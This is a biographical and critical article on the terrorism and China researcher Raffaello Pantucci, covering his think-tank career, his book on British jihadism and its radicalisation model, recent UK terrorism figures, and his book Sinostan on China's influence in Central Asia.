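# Raffaello Pantucci: career, books and commentary on terrorism and China

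## Education and career in London, Washington, Shanghai and Singapore

Raffaello Pantucci is a think-tank researcher who studies terrorism and China's relations with the countries to its west. His terrorism research is mostly about jihadism, the militant Islamist movement that includes al-Qaeda and Islamic State and considers violence a religious duty. His China research is mostly about Central Asia (Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan). He wrote *We Love Death As You Love Life* (2015), on British jihadism, and co-wrote *Sinostan* (2022), on China's influence in Central Asia, with Alexandros Petersen.

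Pantucci's unusual combination of subjects, terrorism and China, probably owes a good deal to where he has lived. He has worked in Washington, London, Shanghai and Singapore, nearly always at think tanks, which are research organisations that write for officials and journalists at least as much as for other scholars. He now works from Hong Kong, with one affiliation in Singapore and another in London, though many online biographies still give older titles.

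### Two degrees and the first jobs

The author's note in *A Typology of Lone Wolves* (Pantucci, 2011), a paper on terrorists who act alone, lists a BA in literature from the University of Manchester and an MA in war studies from King's College London. He took the degrees with a gap between them. In March 2008 he already had a job in London and was still working on the MA, according to a biography reproduced on the *Raffaello Pantucci* page of Powerbase, a wiki.

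After Manchester and before his second degree, Pantucci worked in Washington at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a foreign-policy think tank. He first did research for the executive vice president and later became a research associate in the team that covered Europe. He worked on transatlantic and European political and military affairs. He contributed to CSIS reports in 2005 and 2006, the second on defence technology transfers between the United States and Britain. Neither jihadism nor China appears in the 2008 biography, so he seems to have come only later to the two subjects he is now known for.

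In London, he was again a research associate, this time at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a think tank on military and strategic affairs. He then moved to Shanghai, where he lived for over three years before 2013 as a visiting scholar at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, a research institute, according to RUSI's *Raffaello Pantucci* page. Abbey's, an Australian bookshop, gives his time in China as almost four years in the author biography on its *China's Eurasian Pivot* listing. He must therefore have arrived in about 2009 or 2010.

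He continued to write about terrorism from there. He was an associate fellow of the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation (ICSR) at King's College London, radicalisation being the process by which a person comes to support or use political violence. ICSR published the lone-wolf paper in March 2011. Pantucci announced it on his website the next month, calling it his first large article on the topic and saying he hoped to find support for a longer investigation. He was also starting to get work on China. openDemocracy's *Raffaello Pantucci* page lists him as a China policy associate at the European Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank. Pantucci says only that he held a position there briefly, in *About*, the career page of his website.

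### RUSI, from 2013

In 2013 Pantucci returned to London to join the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank. RUSI gets some of its money from donors and some from grants for particular projects, often from governments. Its departing head, Karin von Hippel, thanked the donors in a statement that Brian Sims reported for *Security Matters* magazine.

Pantucci was RUSI's director of international security studies, and since leaving the staff he has been a senior associate fellow. RUSI's researchers work in groups, each shown on the staff list with a director at the top and senior research fellows, research fellows and project managers below. The director leads the group, and the fellows do most of the research. An associate fellow is an outside expert who keeps a tie to the institute and usually earns a living elsewhere.

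The exact dates of his directorship are unclear. Jonathan Eyal held the post in about 2010, according to Powerbase's *Royal United Services Institute for Defence Studies* page. Pantucci held it by 2015, when he gave evidence to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress. The biography that the USCC published for the hearing describes his first book as forthcoming. He may have started at RUSI in the more junior post of senior research fellow. Longitude's *Raffaello Pantucci* page gives him that title, but the page is undated, so it is weak evidence.

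The end of his directorship is easier to date than the start. *Mr Raffaello Pantucci*, a biography from the Middle East Institute at the National University of Singapore, dates his move to Singapore to 2020. It also has him moving there straight from Shanghai, which omits seven years in London; someone seems to have reused RUSI's text and substituted the new employer. But the first commentary listed under his name by RSIS, the Singapore school he moved to, is dated 10 February 2020, which supports the year. The directorship therefore began somewhere between 2013 and 2015 and was over by about early 2020.

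The best-documented collaboration from those years is the Countering Lone-Actor Terrorism project. A lone actor is someone who plans or carries out a terrorist attack without direction from a group. RUSI led the eighteen-month project with Chatham House, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and Leiden University. According to the literature review *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, with Pantucci as first author, a European Union crime-prevention programme co-funded the work, the Dutch national coordinator for security and counterterrorism gave further support, and the association of British police chiefs was an associate partner. The likely users of the research were therefore also among its backers, which is ordinary for a think tank and a reason to expect the research questions to follow official concerns fairly closely. The review, 25 pages long according to the trade magazine Professional Security,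 covers what researchers knew about lone actors, where the literature fell short, and what to study next.

Pantucci was the sole author of *A Death in Woolwich* (2014), an article on the lone-actor threat in Britain for the institute's *RUSI Journal*. He also worked on China during this period. He and Sarah Lain wrote *China's Eurasian Pivot* (The Portobello Bookshop, *Sarah Lain*), about the Silk Road Economic Belt, the overland part of China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of overseas infrastructure and trade links. Pantucci, Lain and Sue Anne Tay also edited China in Central Asia, a website that collected research and writing on the region.

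RUSI has since rearranged its groups, and its terrorism researchers now belong to one directed by Jessica White, with offices in London, Brussels and Nairobi, according to RUSI's *Conflict, Security and Resilience* page. Their work extends beyond jihadism. RUSI's *Countering Terrorism and Violent Extremism* lists work on the far right, lone actors, terrorist financing and terrorism online, as well as large reviews of the evidence on whether prevention programmes work.

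### Singapore, and the present title

The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) is a graduate school and think tank within Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. It has its own endowment fund and endowed professorships, so it depends less on winning one project after another than a free-standing institute would. Besides teaching graduate students, it trains military officers, national security officials and terrorism analysts. Pantucci works at one of its five research centres, the International Centre for Political Violence and Terrorism Research (ICPVTR). RSIS publishes a periodical on the same subject, *Counter Terrorist Trends and Analyses*, and lists seven issues from 2020 to 2023 under his name.

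In July 2026, RSIS's online profile listed Pantucci as an adjunct senior fellow working from Hong Kong and described his senior fellowship in Singapore as a past job that lasted around three years. Most other biographies list him as a current senior fellow, including those on the websites of ICCT, a counter-terrorism think tank in The Hague (as of September 2025), RUSI (January 2026) and Lawfare (June 2026), and on his own website (November 2025).

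The RSIS profile is the one to believe on the senior fellowship, because RSIS grants the title. It is also the only one of these profiles that describes the fellowship as finished, and somebody had to add that deliberately, whereas a page goes out of date through neglect. Old biographies of Pantucci also stay online for a long time. Fair Observer's *Raffaello Pantucci* page still lists him as a director at RUSI, while Lowy Institute's *Raffaello Pantucci* page lists a senior research fellowship in London and a visiting one in Singapore.

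The dates also fit. Three years from 2020 is 2023, and the RSIS list of his commentaries for the school ends in August 2023. If he became an adjunct at about that time, the pages that call him a "senior fellow", including his own, have been out of date for about three years. Alternatively, he and his editors may just leave out the word "adjunct". The distinction matters a little because RSIS lists adjunct fellows separately from its faculty and research staff, and an adjunct post is normally part-time or honorary. RSIS does not name a main employer in Hong Kong.

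### Boards, testimony and a government strategy

Pantucci has several smaller roles, most of which he lists on his website. He is an associate fellow at the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, which researches how extremists use technology, and wrote at least two pieces for it in 2020. He sits on the editorial boards of the academic journal *Studies in Conflict and Terrorism* and the *RUSI Journal*. He advises Hedayah, a centre in Abu Dhabi that works against violent extremism, and the International Counter-Terrorism Young Network. He co-founded Young China Watchers, a network for people who follow China. He also writes for newspapers and has presented documentaries for the BBC.

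RSIS also credits him with advising governments in Europe and Asia and testifying before legislative committees in the United States, Britain and Europe. The American testimony is easy to confirm. USCC's *Raffaello Pantucci* biography, from 2022, records that he had last testified at its 2015 hearing on China and Central Asia before returning in 2022 to discuss China and Afghanistan. The USCC is a commission Congress created to inform legislators, not a legislative committee itself. Public records offer less support for the British testimony. UK Parliament's *Royal United Services Institute (RUSI)* page lists "Director International Security Studies" among the institute's positions but doesn't name the people who held them, and Pantucci was not the only person to hold that one.

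The British government has also quoted his work in CONTEST, its counter-terrorism strategy. The government set up CONTEST in 2003 and has revised it several times; the July 2023 version was the fourth, according to the Home Office's *CONTEST 2023 Factsheet* (2023). The UK government's *Counter-terrorism strategy (CONTEST)* (2011) page defines the strategy's four strands: Pursue aims to stop attacks, Prevent to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism, Protect to strengthen defences, and Prepare to limit the damage when an attack happens.

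RSIS does not say which edition of the strategy quotes Pantucci, or which of his works it quotes. It appears to be the edition of 12 July 2011, quoting the lone-wolf paper that ICSR had published four months earlier. The paper would have been timely, because the government was widening the strategy in that edition to cover all forms of terrorism, and Pantucci wrote in the paper that he had been surprised to find so little research on lone-wolf terrorism.

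Pantucci's 2011 terms differ slightly from those researchers use now. He defined a "lone wolf" as a person who pursues Islamist terrorist goals alone. A "lone wolf pack", a phrase he admitted was paradoxical, was a small isolated group with no outside direction and no formal link to a larger organisation. For comparison, he included the "lone attacker", whom a terrorist group sends out to act alone. This person is not a lone actor in the present sense, because a group gives the orders.

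Twelve years later the idea was central to British strategy. *The United Kingdom's Strategy for Countering Terrorism 2023* describes the threat in Britain as "dominated by individuals or small groups acting outside of organised terrorist networks". This is close to Pantucci's lone wolves and packs combined, except that it now includes the extreme right as well as Islamists. Crediting the paper with this would overstate its influence, since by 2023 British officials had years of their own cases to draw on. A quotation in a strategy is evidence that someone in government read the work, but not that it changed a policy.

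## "We Love Death As You Love Life": how British jihadism grew

On 7 July 2005 four men who had grown up in Britain blew themselves up on London's public transport and killed 52 people. In his first book, published in March 2015 while he was at RUSI, Pantucci tries to explain how Mohammed Siddique Khan, who led the attack, and others like him came to reject their society violently enough to bomb it.

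In a Carnegie Council interview, *We Love Death as You Love Life* (2016), Pantucci said that individual terrorism cases got plenty of press coverage at the arrest and again at the trial, but he couldn't find anything that pieced them together. He went through court records and press reports, and talked to people from the communities concerned, the security forces and the jihadist scene. The book is mostly narrative. In a review for a University of Łódź journal, *Raffaello Pantucci, "We love death as you love life"* (2015), Machnikowski wrote that Pantucci knew the theoretical debate about radicalisation well and was right to concentrate on history, demography and actual cases.

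The title comes from the video that Khan recorded before the attack and that al-Qaeda later released. A *Financial Times* review carried by the Greek news site Euro2day, *We Love Death as You Love Life by Raffaello Pantucci*, traces the phrase to Osama bin Laden in the late 1990s. The review also cites a later version, written in a farewell note to his parents by Brusthom Ziamani, a London teenager caught with a knife and a hammer in his backpack. Pantucci interprets the line as a boast about faith, in which jihadists set themselves apart from people attached to this world by saying that they look to the next.

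### From migration to the London bombings

*We Love Death As You Love Life* (2015) starts with post-war migration. The chapter list on the page of its publisher, Hurst, runs from South Asian and Arab migration, and the quarrels over places such as Kashmir that came with it, to alienation in Bradford and other towns. Migration created communities with family and political ties to the regions where jihadists would later fight, though it did not in itself make anyone a jihadist. Some of the children in these communities felt at home neither in their parents' culture nor in Britain.

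The Rushdie affair came next. Many Muslims considered Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses* (1988) blasphemous, protesters in Bradford burned a copy, and in 1989 Iran's leader called for Rushdie's death. According to Prospect's *Book review* (2015), a distinct British Muslim identity took shape during this controversy, around the time foreign preachers were bringing Middle Eastern political disputes to British Muslims. Pantucci's argument depends on this timing, because the preachers found an audience that had just begun to think of itself as Muslim in a political sense.

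Some of the newcomers were veterans of the war against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, which ended in 1989. Others were preachers and organisers. Abu Hamza al-Masri led a group called Supporters of Shariah, and Omar Bakri Mohammed built up the British branch of Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist party that wants to replace nation-states with a caliphate. The deaths of Muslims in Europe during the Bosnian war of the 1990s then gave them a cause. French security officials called the scene "Londonistan". The Financial Times reviewer notes that the British government mostly left it alone because it believed the radicals were focused overseas.

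For a while that belief was roughly correct. Pantucci told the Carnegie Council that British volunteers had turned up on nearly every jihadist battlefield since Afghanistan, and the early British attacks, notably in Yemen in 1998, took place abroad. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq mobilised people whom the preachers had already prepared. Plots inside Britain followed quickly. The police broke up one cell that planned to use a fertiliser bomb (Operation Crevice, 2004) and another under Dhiren Barot (Operation Rhyme, also 2004), but they missed Khan's. Two weeks after his attack, a second group's bombs failed to explode in London, and in 2006 the police stopped a plot to blow up airliners over the Atlantic (Operation Overt).

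Pantucci calls this last plot the crest of the first wave. His final chapters cover Somalia, the internet and lone wolves, and he ends by warning that "the undercurrents of a new storm surge are building".

The sequence convincingly explains where the ideas and contacts came from, but it can't explain why these four men acted when thousands of others with the same background did not. Pantucci addresses that question with a fairly simple theory about individuals.

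### Three drivers and a fruit machine

Pantucci compares radicalisation to a fruit machine (slot machine). In Owen Bennett-Jones's summary in the London Review of Books, a recruiter hits the jackpot when ideology, grievance and mobilisation all come up at once.

Grievance is a sense of being wronged by the world, whether through a personal injury or through identification with people suffering elsewhere. Ideology is the set of ideas used to explain the injury and decide how to respond, in this case by imposing a global caliphate by force, with death for dissenters. Pantucci traces many of these ideas to two schools of thought. Salafists want to return to the social conditions of the Prophet's time. Deobandis follow a literalist tradition that began at an Indian seminary in 1867, and they run nearly half of Britain's mosques.

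Mobilisation is contact with people who are already involved. Bennett-Jones, who reviewed the book, says it generally happens online, or in a few cases through a charismatic local recruiter. Pantucci, however, told the Carnegie Council that it is a very social activity, and that in the period he studied he saw little sign of people radicalising alone at a computer. He is the better authority on his own model, though the two may differ partly because they were describing different periods. By 2015, Bennett-Jones had Islamic State's online recruiters in mind.

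The July 2005 cell fits all three. Khan and his fellow bomber Shehzad Tanweer stated their grievances in videos. Khan complained of atrocities "against my people all over the world", and Tanweer listed Palestine, Afghanistan, Chechnya and Iraq. Neither man had suffered in any of those places, so their grievance came from identifying with Muslims who had. Their ideology turned this sympathy into a duty to kill. Khan argued that British voters were directly responsible for what their governments did, and that he was directly responsible for avenging his fellow Muslims. Pantucci thinks jihadism attracted Khan because his parents' generation practised a ritual, apolitical faith, while jihadism "connects the individual to the global" and "offers empowerment", in words quoted by Prospect. For mobilisation, the men had one another, Khan as leader, and a link to al-Qaeda close enough that it released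 his video.

Pantucci insists that British jihadists fit no profile. They ranged from well integrated to marginal, and included very young people, women and converts. More came from South Asian families than from other groups, but most British Muslims have South Asian origins. There was no single pathway either. Among those who later left for Syria, he told the Carnegie Council, some wanted to atone for a criminal past, some followed a cousin or a friend, some believed the prophecies about the end of the world, and some liked the idea of running around a camp with a gun.

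Pantucci said that every cell had a charismatic leader, a member whom the others considered the religious expert, and a convert whose zeal spurred them on. The expert was often wrong about the religion. Pantucci's favourite example of how little jihadists could know about Islam is a group of British volunteers for Syria who took along a copy of *Islam for Dummies*. Saying that every cell had these three roles is a strong claim for this sort of evidence, and it isn't hard to find somebody to fit each role in a group of four or five people.

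### Does the model predict or only describe?

In the same interview Pantucci conceded that some people with a grievance, extremist contacts and access to the ideology never turn to violence, and that it was sometimes very difficult to understand why. This is the main difficulty with the fruit machine comparison, since a real machine pays out whenever the symbols line up. The three drivers are at best necessary for jihadist violence, not sufficient.

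The number of false positives the model produces depends on how strictly one defines ideology. If ideology means only exposure to a school of thought that jihadists have drawn on, nearly everyone who fits the model would be a false positive. According to Bennett-Jones, the most senior Deobandi cleric in Britain had influence over mosques that hundreds of thousands of people attended, while Hurst estimates that jihadist ideas have drawn hundreds of young British Muslims to fight, at home or abroad. If ideology means a belief in killing for the caliphate, far fewer people would fit the model. But someone who believes that has already radicalised in most of the ways that matter, so the model would explain little.

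The choice of cases adds to the problem. Pantucci studied people who became jihadists, largely through records that exist because the police caught them or because they died. A history of plots has no comparison group of people who shared the same anger and some of the same friends but did not become jihadists, so it can't show how much each driver raises the odds.

The model is more useful for ruling out causes. Pantucci gives little weight to poverty, arguing that many poor people with legitimate grievances never turn to violence. That argument alone is unfair, because it applies equally to his own three drivers. A stronger argument is that many jihadists were not poor. Bennett-Jones mentions Omar Sheikh, who took part in the murder of the journalist Daniel Pearl and had attended the London School of Economics, and Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb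 in his underpants and had studied at University College London. So poverty isn't necessary for someone to become a jihadist, whereas a jihadist with no grievance would be hard to find.

Pantucci takes Western foreign policy more seriously as a source of grievance. Bennett-Jones doubts that the link is so direct. He argues that jihadists in Pakistan did not run short of recruits when the United States suspended drone strikes there. This is a weak test of a theory about Britain, and grievances can outlast the policy that caused them.

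The model's claim about mobilisation is the easiest to refute. Lone actors are the hard case, because a series of attackers who had no contact with other extremists would disprove the claim, unless talking to strangers online counts as contact.

A model that can't identify individuals may still help officials. In 2016 Pantucci recommended finding out what was going wrong in a particular place and working on that, by supporting newly religious prisoners after their release, calming tensions between communities before extremists exploit them, and going after recruiters. Each measure weakens one or two of the drivers locally. He expected them to reduce the problem but not end it, because he thinks organised societies have always had some discontented people who turn to violence, from the anarchists of the early 1900s to the militants of the 1970s.

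### Identity, Islamic State and the reviewers

Reviewers liked the research. The Financial Times called the book the most articulate and carefully researched account of its subject to date, Machnikowski thought it a must-read, and Prospect found it "sober, informative and nuanced", if "a touch dry". The BBC journalist Innes Bowen praised Pantucci for not putting all the blame either on foreign policy and poverty or on preachers and multiculturalism. Bowen's comment is on Hurst's page, where one would expect only praise. (One of the tributes there is to an account of European integration, and evidently belongs to a different book.)

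Bennett-Jones makes the most serious objection, that Pantucci neglects identity. They disagree about a conversation among 14-year-olds in Rotherham, who describe themselves as Muslim, British Asian, or both. Pantucci thinks the teenagers are confidently blending identities, while Bennett-Jones thinks they are bewildered and that groups such as Hizb ut-Tahrir do well because they offer a way out of the confusion. He also points out that Khan divided the world into "we" and "you" in almost every sentence of his video.

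He has a point about the video, though a few teenagers in one town are limited evidence. Pantucci kept to his three drivers in the 2016 interview, but his book does discuss identity. It has a chapter on alienation, and his remark that jihadism connects the individual to the global is about belonging. The dispute is mostly over whether identity should count as a separate driver. Adding it would not help predict who becomes a terrorist, because far more teenagers are confused about their identity than turn to terrorism.

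Three of the reviewers also regret that the book has little or nothing on Islamic State, which declared its caliphate in June 2014, nine months before publication. Machnikowski considered this the only weakness. Pantucci had already explained in the opening pages that the book looked back and centred on 2005. By 2016 he was applying the same three drivers, with some success, to the Britons who had joined Islamic State. However, the great variety of motives he found among them would also be expected if the categories were broad enough to fit nearly anybody.

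### The British threat in 2025 and 2026

Britain's headline terrorism arrest figures are now almost useless for judging the book. Police made 3,867 terrorism-related arrests in the year to June 2026, up from 234 the year before, according to the Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2026). The government banned Palestine Action, a pro-Palestinian protest group, as a terrorist organisation in July 2025, and Novara Media's *UK Terrorism Arrests up 1,553% Since Palestine Action Ban* (2026) reported that 94% of the arrests were linked to the ban.

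The Home Office's March 2026 release in the same series separates people arrested for supporting Palestine Action in the calendar year 2025, whose average age was 59, from the others arrested that year. There were 255 other arrests, close to the previous year's 250. The people in this group had an average age of 31; 92% were male and 15% were under 18.

The arrest figures are not much help on ideology. Other official figures are more useful, but the ideological breakdown varies greatly depending on what is counted. The table's split for MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, comes from techUK's *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024). The prison figures come from the Home Office. The last row, on referrals to CONTEST's Prevent strand, comes from STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*.

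| What is counted | Islamist | Extreme right-wing | Other, mixed or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI5's counter-terrorist work, October 2024 | about 75% | about 25% | – |
| People in custody for terrorism, December 2025 | 58% | 29% | 13% |
| Prevent referrals, year to September 2025 | 8% | 20% | about 72% |

The first two rows are the better guide to who is dangerous. Prison numbers lag because long sentences keep people from old plots in the count, but everyone counted has faced a serious charge. A Prevent referral only means that somebody was worried. The Home Office's *Prevent programme factsheet 2026* (2026) explains that the programme has to consider susceptibility as well as cases where an ideology has taken hold, so it isn't surprising that 56% of referrals had no identified ideology. The Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (2026) shows that in October 2026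 the government still considered Islamist terrorism the most prevalent and dangerous kind. The national threat level was then "severe", meaning that an attack was highly likely within six months. Pantucci's subject is therefore still the largest part of the threat, but a history of jihadism leaves out a good deal of the rest.

Pantucci's history leaves out many of the youngest people now referred to Prevent. The programme received a record 10,293 referrals in the year to September 2025, according to Eastern Eye's *Children aged 11 to 15 lead extreme right-wing referrals, data shows*, and LBC reported that 36% of them concerned children aged 11 to 15. Islamist referrals were older. Their largest age group was 31 to 40, according to Sky News' *Record number of referrals to counter-terror programme as cases surge* (2026). Khan was 30 when he died. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said in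 October 2026 that the most marked trend of the past year was a rise in cases where anti-immigration and anti-Muslim grievance turns into terrorist intent. Anadolu's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* also reports him saying that MI5 had investigated a 13-year-old right-wing extremist. Grievance and ideology are easy to find in such cases, and Pantucci's model may well apply to them even though his history does not cover them.

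Mobilisation has changed the most since 2005. MI5's teams now mostly investigate individuals and small groups rather than the larger, established networks of the past, according to Counter Terror Business' *MI5 director general gives annual threat update*, on McCallum's October 2025 speech. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026), the government's independent reviewer of terrorism law, lists online inspiration, lone-actor plots and personal grievances among the main features of recent terrorism. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State still direct some attacks. But there is no longer an open scene like that of 1990s London, where a young man could walk into a mosque and meet a veteran of the Afghan war. Researchers who still consider contact with other extremists a necessary condition now have to look for much of that contact online.

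## "Sinostan": how China gained influence in Central Asia

Pantucci's second book grew out of his years in Shanghai. With Alexandros Petersen, an American specialist in energy politics, he set out to learn what China was doing in Central Asia when most writing on the region was about Russia. In *Sinostan: China's Inadvertent Empire*, Pantucci and Petersen (2022) argue that China became the region's most important outside power without planning to dominate it, and that it avoids the responsibilities that come with the position.

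Pantucci said in a 2023 interview on The China Project's podcast, *China in the Eurasian heartland*, that he and Petersen had known each other since the early 2000s, when both had junior jobs in Washington. Petersen worked on pipeline politics. According to his obituary in Newsday, he believed that Central Asian countries would depend less on Moscow if they could sell their energy to the West. China became the big new customer instead.

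Petersen died before they finished the book. On 17 January 2014 a Taliban suicide bomber blew himself up at the entrance to a Kabul restaurant popular with foreigners, and two gunmen went in and shot the people inside. The attack killed 21 people. Petersen was 29, had just taken a job at the American University of Afghanistan and had been in Kabul less than a week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Alexandros Petersen, 1984-2014*.

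By then the pair had written 50,000 to 60,000 words. Pantucci found it hard to return to the manuscript, but he kept researching the subject and eventually finished the book. It was published in April 2022, according to RSIS's *Sinostan* (2022). Pantucci wrote "we" throughout, even for meetings he attended alone or with other colleagues, and explained this in the preface. According to Hess (2022), in *China's "detached" power*, he also wrote there that Petersen "might have been less forgiving" of Beijing. So the book's gentler judgements of China are probably Pantucci's own.

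### Ten years of conversations

Pantucci and Petersen began their research before Xi Jinping announced the Belt and Road Initiative in 2013. They won a grant and spent up to two years travelling around Central Asia, Xinjiang (China's far western region) and neighbouring countries, and Pantucci kept going back. They talked to officials, students, truck drivers, market traders and fellow plane passengers. *This Is Stealth Empire* (Hansen, 2023) describes a conversation they started with a Chinese businessman in the departure lounge at Bishkek. He dodged every question about his work and showed them photographs of a Tajik security official in full dress uniform.

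*Sinostan* describes some return visits to traders whose companies had grown much bigger in five years. Few other researchers have that kind of before-and-after evidence. Oliver Farry, reviewing the book in The Irish Times, found it surprisingly vivid for an academic work. Kaiser Kuo, who interviewed Pantucci for a podcast, enjoyed the stories but struggled to draw conclusions from them. Pantucci accepted that the book could seem impressionistic and said that the situation in the region was just as mixed.

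The method shows clearly what Chinese influence looks like in a bazaar or on a building site, but less clearly what China's leaders intend. This matters because calling that influence "inadvertent" is a claim about their intentions.

### What "inadvertent" and "empire" claim

Pantucci argues that planned infrastructure projects and independent private traders together gave China a dominance in Central Asia that nobody in Beijing had designed. State banks financed the roads and pipelines, state companies built them, and officials negotiated the contracts, but he told The China Project that there was "no driving strategic plan". In an April 2022 essay for LSE, the economist George Magnus summarised the argument as China stepping into the leading role without thinking through the consequences.

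"Empire" is the less precise word, because China doesn't govern the five countries, and Hess notes that it has not turned its economic weight into political hegemony. Pantucci's later description of China as "probably the most consequential power in the region" is easier to defend. Still, he had heard second-hand stories of Chinese ambassadors behaving in a fairly imperial way. The ambassador in Kyrgyzstan reportedly summoned ministry officials to the embassy to reprimand them, and an ambassador in Tajikistan reportedly told an official to leave a meeting in the official's own ministry.

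### Xinjiang comes first

Pantucci and Petersen trace China's policy in Central Asia to its worries about Xinjiang. The region is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people, many of whom resent Chinese rule. It borders three of the five Central Asian states, and Uyghur communities live across the border. In 1994 China's premier, Li Peng, visited four Central Asian capitals and in each one raised the subjects of new silk roads and help against dissidents. Trade was supposed to make Xinjiang prosperous and therefore calm, while friendly governments next door stopped Uyghur activists from organising in their countries.

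Beijing relied on security as well as prosperity. Pantucci went to Xinjiang about once a year until 2017 and saw the security tighten each time. On his last trip, guards emptied his bag in Shanghai before he boarded the plane. By then China was building the camps where it detained Uyghurs, Kazakhs and others on a huge scale. Central Asian governments mostly kept quiet. Officials told Pantucci that how China treated people inside its borders was its own affair, and he suspected that some of them did not want questions about their own prisons. Kazakhstan did lobby for some of the ethnic Kazakhs, and Hansen adds that its courts granted asylum to a few.

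Reviewers disagree about this part of the book. Hansen, a historian at Yale, admires its long chronology, which starts well before the riots of 2009. Tanrikut (2026), in *Book Review*, finds the material on the camps limited, though he accepts that the subject and the timing of the research made this hard to avoid. He also objects that Pantucci and Petersen list attacks in Xinjiang without explaining the repression that preceded them. If repression feeds the violence, the idea that trade will pacify Xinjiang is only Beijing's theory, and China's own police may be undermining it. Pantucci did distinguish between incidents in the interview, saying that some were plainly terrorism, that others involved villagers furious with the local police, and that Beijing lumped them together.

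### Confucius Institutes and a gas pipeline

Confucius Institutes are language and culture centres that China sets up abroad, each paired with a Chinese university. Western critics often treat them as instruments of state influence. By the time he first submitted the manuscript, Pantucci thought he had visited every one in Central Asia. He found earnest young teachers, whom he compared to American Peace Corps volunteers, and older professors sent by the partner universities. Some of the professors loved the place and were learning the local language, while others thought their students were lazy. Hess reports that the institutes had no common policy or quality standard, and that one teacher in Bishkek thought Central Asians should be more grateful.

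Few of the students cared much about Chinese culture. They were learning Mandarin because their parents had told them to or because they expected it to lead to a job. Such goodwill depends on the jobs being available. In a later project with Kyrgyz researchers, Pantucci heard from many Mandarin speakers that they had not found the work they expected.

This is good evidence that Chinese soft power is clumsy, but weaker evidence that it is inadvertent. Beijing meant the institutes to win friends, even if they did it badly.

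The gas pipeline from Turkmenistan is even harder to describe as an accident. Hansen considers the book's account of it one of the best parts. In 2008 a British consulting firm declared Turkmenistan's gas reserves the fourth largest in the world. China built its pipeline in 18 months, and Turkmen gas now reaches cities on China's east coast, more than 10,000 kilometres away. Russia lost its hold on the gas, but Turkmenistan came to depend on China instead. When China stopped buying early in the pandemic, Turkmenistan ran short of cash, and its attempts to sell to Afghanistan, Pakistan and India have so far failed.

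China needs the arrangement less. Oil and gas from Central Asia make up under a tenth of its energy imports, although no hostile navy can block them. A government that becomes the main customer of a landlocked exporter can hardly fail to notice the leverage this gives it, even if it wanted only the gas. "Inadvertent" therefore doesn't fit this project. If the word applies at all, it applies to China's combined influence across the region.

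### Working alongside Russia

Pantucci thinks the common view that Russia provides security in Central Asia while China does business is out of date. China sells drones and communications equipment to the region. It also beat Russia to a Kazakh contract for a military transport aircraft, offering a plane that he says Chinese engineers had copied from a Russian one. China's People's Armed Police, a domestic security force, has a base in Tajikistan. In Magnus's reading of the book, the region's goods and infrastructure once came from Moscow and now come largely from Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang.

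Pantucci does not expect China and Russia to compete for the region. Both governments want it to stay quiet, and they value their alignment against the United States too much to fight over Central Asia. He thinks the Central Asian governments lose out, because they like to play great powers off against each other and can't do so when those powers have agreed not to quarrel.

Russia also still does things that China won't. In January 2022 it sent troops to Kazakhstan to help the government through violent unrest. RSIS lists three articles that Pantucci wrote on the crisis within ten days, including "Why China won't lose sleep over Russian troops in Kazakhstan". He later said he couldn't imagine China sending soldiers in such a case, because it would wait and talk to whoever won.

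### Accident or stealth

Xi announced a programme for a whole continent, and the Communist Party has since written it into its constitution, which makes it hard to call China's empire accidental. Hansen praises nearly everything else in *Sinostan* but rejects its subtitle, which describes the empire as inadvertent. She calls it a "stealth empire" and suggests that China may have succeeded in such a sensitive region because it never said what it was doing. Luca Anceschi, who teaches Eurasian studies at Glasgow, takes a similar view on the New Books Network, calling the policy "only superficially uncoordinated". Tanrikut points out that the Han, Tang and Qing dynasties also pushed westward, and he thinks the apparent incoherence may be a gradual style of statecraft. Sciorati (2025) reviewed the book for *Asian Studies Review*.

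Pantucci argues that Belt and Road was "a name being put on something that had already been happening". In his account, Chinese companies were building in Central Asia before Beijing described the result as a strategy and then copied the model elsewhere. China and Kazakhstan agreed on an oil pipeline in 1997, which supports his account. But the chronology also supports his critics, because China pursued the same two aims from 1994 onwards, and that is a policy whether or not the government called it one.

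When Pantucci described the Chinese plan he thought he saw in Central Asia, academics in Beijing and Shanghai replied that China had no such ambitions. He suspects they heard an accusation that China wanted to take over the region. The interviews can't settle whether there was a secret plan, because the academics would have given the same answer either way. The stealth theory is also weak, because silence counts as evidence for it, which makes it very difficult to refute.

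A better test is what China does when somebody offers it more power, and Afghanistan has been offering since 2021.

### Afghanistan, Ukraine and the limits of the argument

A Chinese company signed a contract for the Mes Aynak copper mine, south-east of Kabul, in 2007, but Pantucci says it then did nothing. Carnegie Endowment (2013) described Chinese investments in Afghanistan, including this one, as having had "mixed success", which was too favourable. After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they had to pursue Chinese investment, though many commentators had expected China to rush in. Mullah Baradar, one of the most senior Taliban leaders, went to the mine to ask for work to start, and a minister pleaded for Afghanistan to be included in Belt and Road. Private Chinese businessmen did arrive, because the country had become much safer, but the Chinese state mostly held back, wary of sanctions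 and of a government with no experience of large projects. *Sinostan* describes China as "doomed to play a significant role" in Afghanistan and "studiously avoiding" that role.

In *China's Current Security Approaches and Interests in Afghanistan*, Pantucci (2022) made the same argument to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that May. He called China "a fundamentally solipsistic regional security actor", meaning that it protects itself and leaves the region's security to others. He said analysts had read too much into the base in Tajikistan. China doubted that Tajik forces could watch the Afghan border and wanted to monitor it directly. Russia, which has a much larger base in the country, sees itself as the guarantor of the whole region's security.

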